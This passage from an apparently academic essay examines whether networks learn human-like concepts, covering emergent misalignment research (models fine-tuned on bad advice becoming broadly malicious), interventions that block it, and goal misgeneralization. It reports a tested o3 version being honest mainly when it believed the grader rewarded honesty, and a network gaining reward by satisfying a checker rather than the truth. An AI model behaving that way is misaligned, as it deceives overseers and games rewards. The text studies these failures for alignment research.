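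The invisible features remain predictive on pictures the network has never seen, whereas grue has had no predictive success that green lacks. These predicates therefore differ from grue in the respect that made it troubling. The colour-channel rules that Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned are a mild example of such predicates.

Buckner leaves open whether the invisible features are real parts of the world or *artifacts* of the method, like the lens flare that a bright light leaves in a photograph. Lens flare is useful for predicting where the sun is, but a scientist would not list it among the things in the scene. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of which features are artifacts before anyone can say whether science should rely on these features.

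Whether such a pattern is an artifact or a real property that people have missed matters less for a learned goal. Suppose a robot's reward depended on a classifier of this kind. The invisible pattern and the intended object would appear together in ordinary rooms, but an altered picture would separate them, as moving the coin separated it from the wall. Either way, the robot would be pursuing something its designers had not intended. Other networks might well classify the altered picture the same way, since adversarial examples transfer between networks.

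People may be able to perceive some of these features, though. In a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, people shown meaningless patterns guessed the computer's labels for them much better than chance.

### Changing a concept during training

Networks could have similar representations without using them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation, and that researchers should judge a representation by what it does in a task. The most direct test is to interfere with a concept and see whether the network then learns something different.

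Researchers have run experiments of this kind on *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to write insecure code or give bad medical advice sometimes also starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "give bad medical advice", and a broad one, such as "behave like a malicious character", and some models partly learn the broad one.

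Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after such training. Several features linked to kinds of character had changed, and one that they call the toxic persona controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. They could also use it to predict which models would misbehave.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) intervened in training. Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice.

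1. They fine-tuned the model in the usual way and listed the features that became much stronger or weaker.
2. They kept the features that worked in both directions. Pushing such a feature one way made the original model misbehave, and pushing it the other way made the misaligned model behave better.
3. They fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty, which applied only when one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in a frozen copy of the original.

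The new training loss was

total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a high λ, malicious answers outside the training topic fell by 93% on average across six topics, including some that the researchers had not used to find the features. The model still learned to give the bad advice it was trained on, with only about a 4% loss of performance there, and incoherent answers rose by about 3 percentage points.

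The starting model and the examples were the same with and without the penalty, so the model generalized differently because some of its internal features could not grow. This is much better evidence that representations influence generalization than a correlation would be. But the researchers already knew which generalization they didn't want, and used a misaligned model to find the features behind it. The experiment therefore shows that people can steer between two generalizations through a network's concepts, but not that those concepts lead to the right one without intervention.

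The block also stopped working after prolonged fine-tuning, and the misbehaviour came back, apparently through other features or layers. One would expect this if autoencoder features, though they can be useful for intervening on a network, are one way of dividing up a region and not the network's only working parts.

A second kind of intervention gave a similar result. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing a small set of weights *before* fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports substantially reduced the broad misbehaviour in every condition. Removing weights identified with one topic often reduced the misbehaviour caused by another, so the topics seem to share some of the same machinery.

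Separately trained models seem to use similar concepts here. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined four models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened the same kinds of features in all of them: requests to get round a model's restrictions, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. People sorted the features by hand, so the study matched descriptions of features rather than the directions themselves.

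It is less clear how often models learn the broad rule. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds, mostly among the largest. Apparently, a model can have the concept of a malicious character without generalizing to it.

### Having a concept and pursuing it

The original Llama model in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment behaved well, but steering it along certain features made it malicious, so it could already play a malicious character. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model. This is easier to explain if the model had kept its earlier concepts and only stopped acting on them.

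A network can therefore represent the intended goal and still be trained towards another. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested usually kept its promise only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it did not lack the concept of honesty. *Convergence Without Understanding* also supports this, as it found that the similarity between language models' representations was concentrated in the stages that process the input and did not extend to those that produce the answer.

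Natural abstractions would still help designers. Wentworth observes that people care about things like trees and windows, and hardly ever about fluctuations in quantum fields. If a network already has concepts for trees and windows, it can learn goals about them more easily, and designers have far fewer candidate goals to worry about.

But proxy goals are often just as natural. Any patch of a gem's surface reveals its colour, and several views of a room reveal which wall the gem is near, so colour and position can both be natural latents. The same goes for the two rules in Friedl and colleagues' weather example. A capable network benefits from representing both the truth and what a human checker would accept, because both help it predict what people write. The more reliably networks arrive at human concepts, the more likely each is to represent both, and a network could get full reward in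 training by pursuing either.
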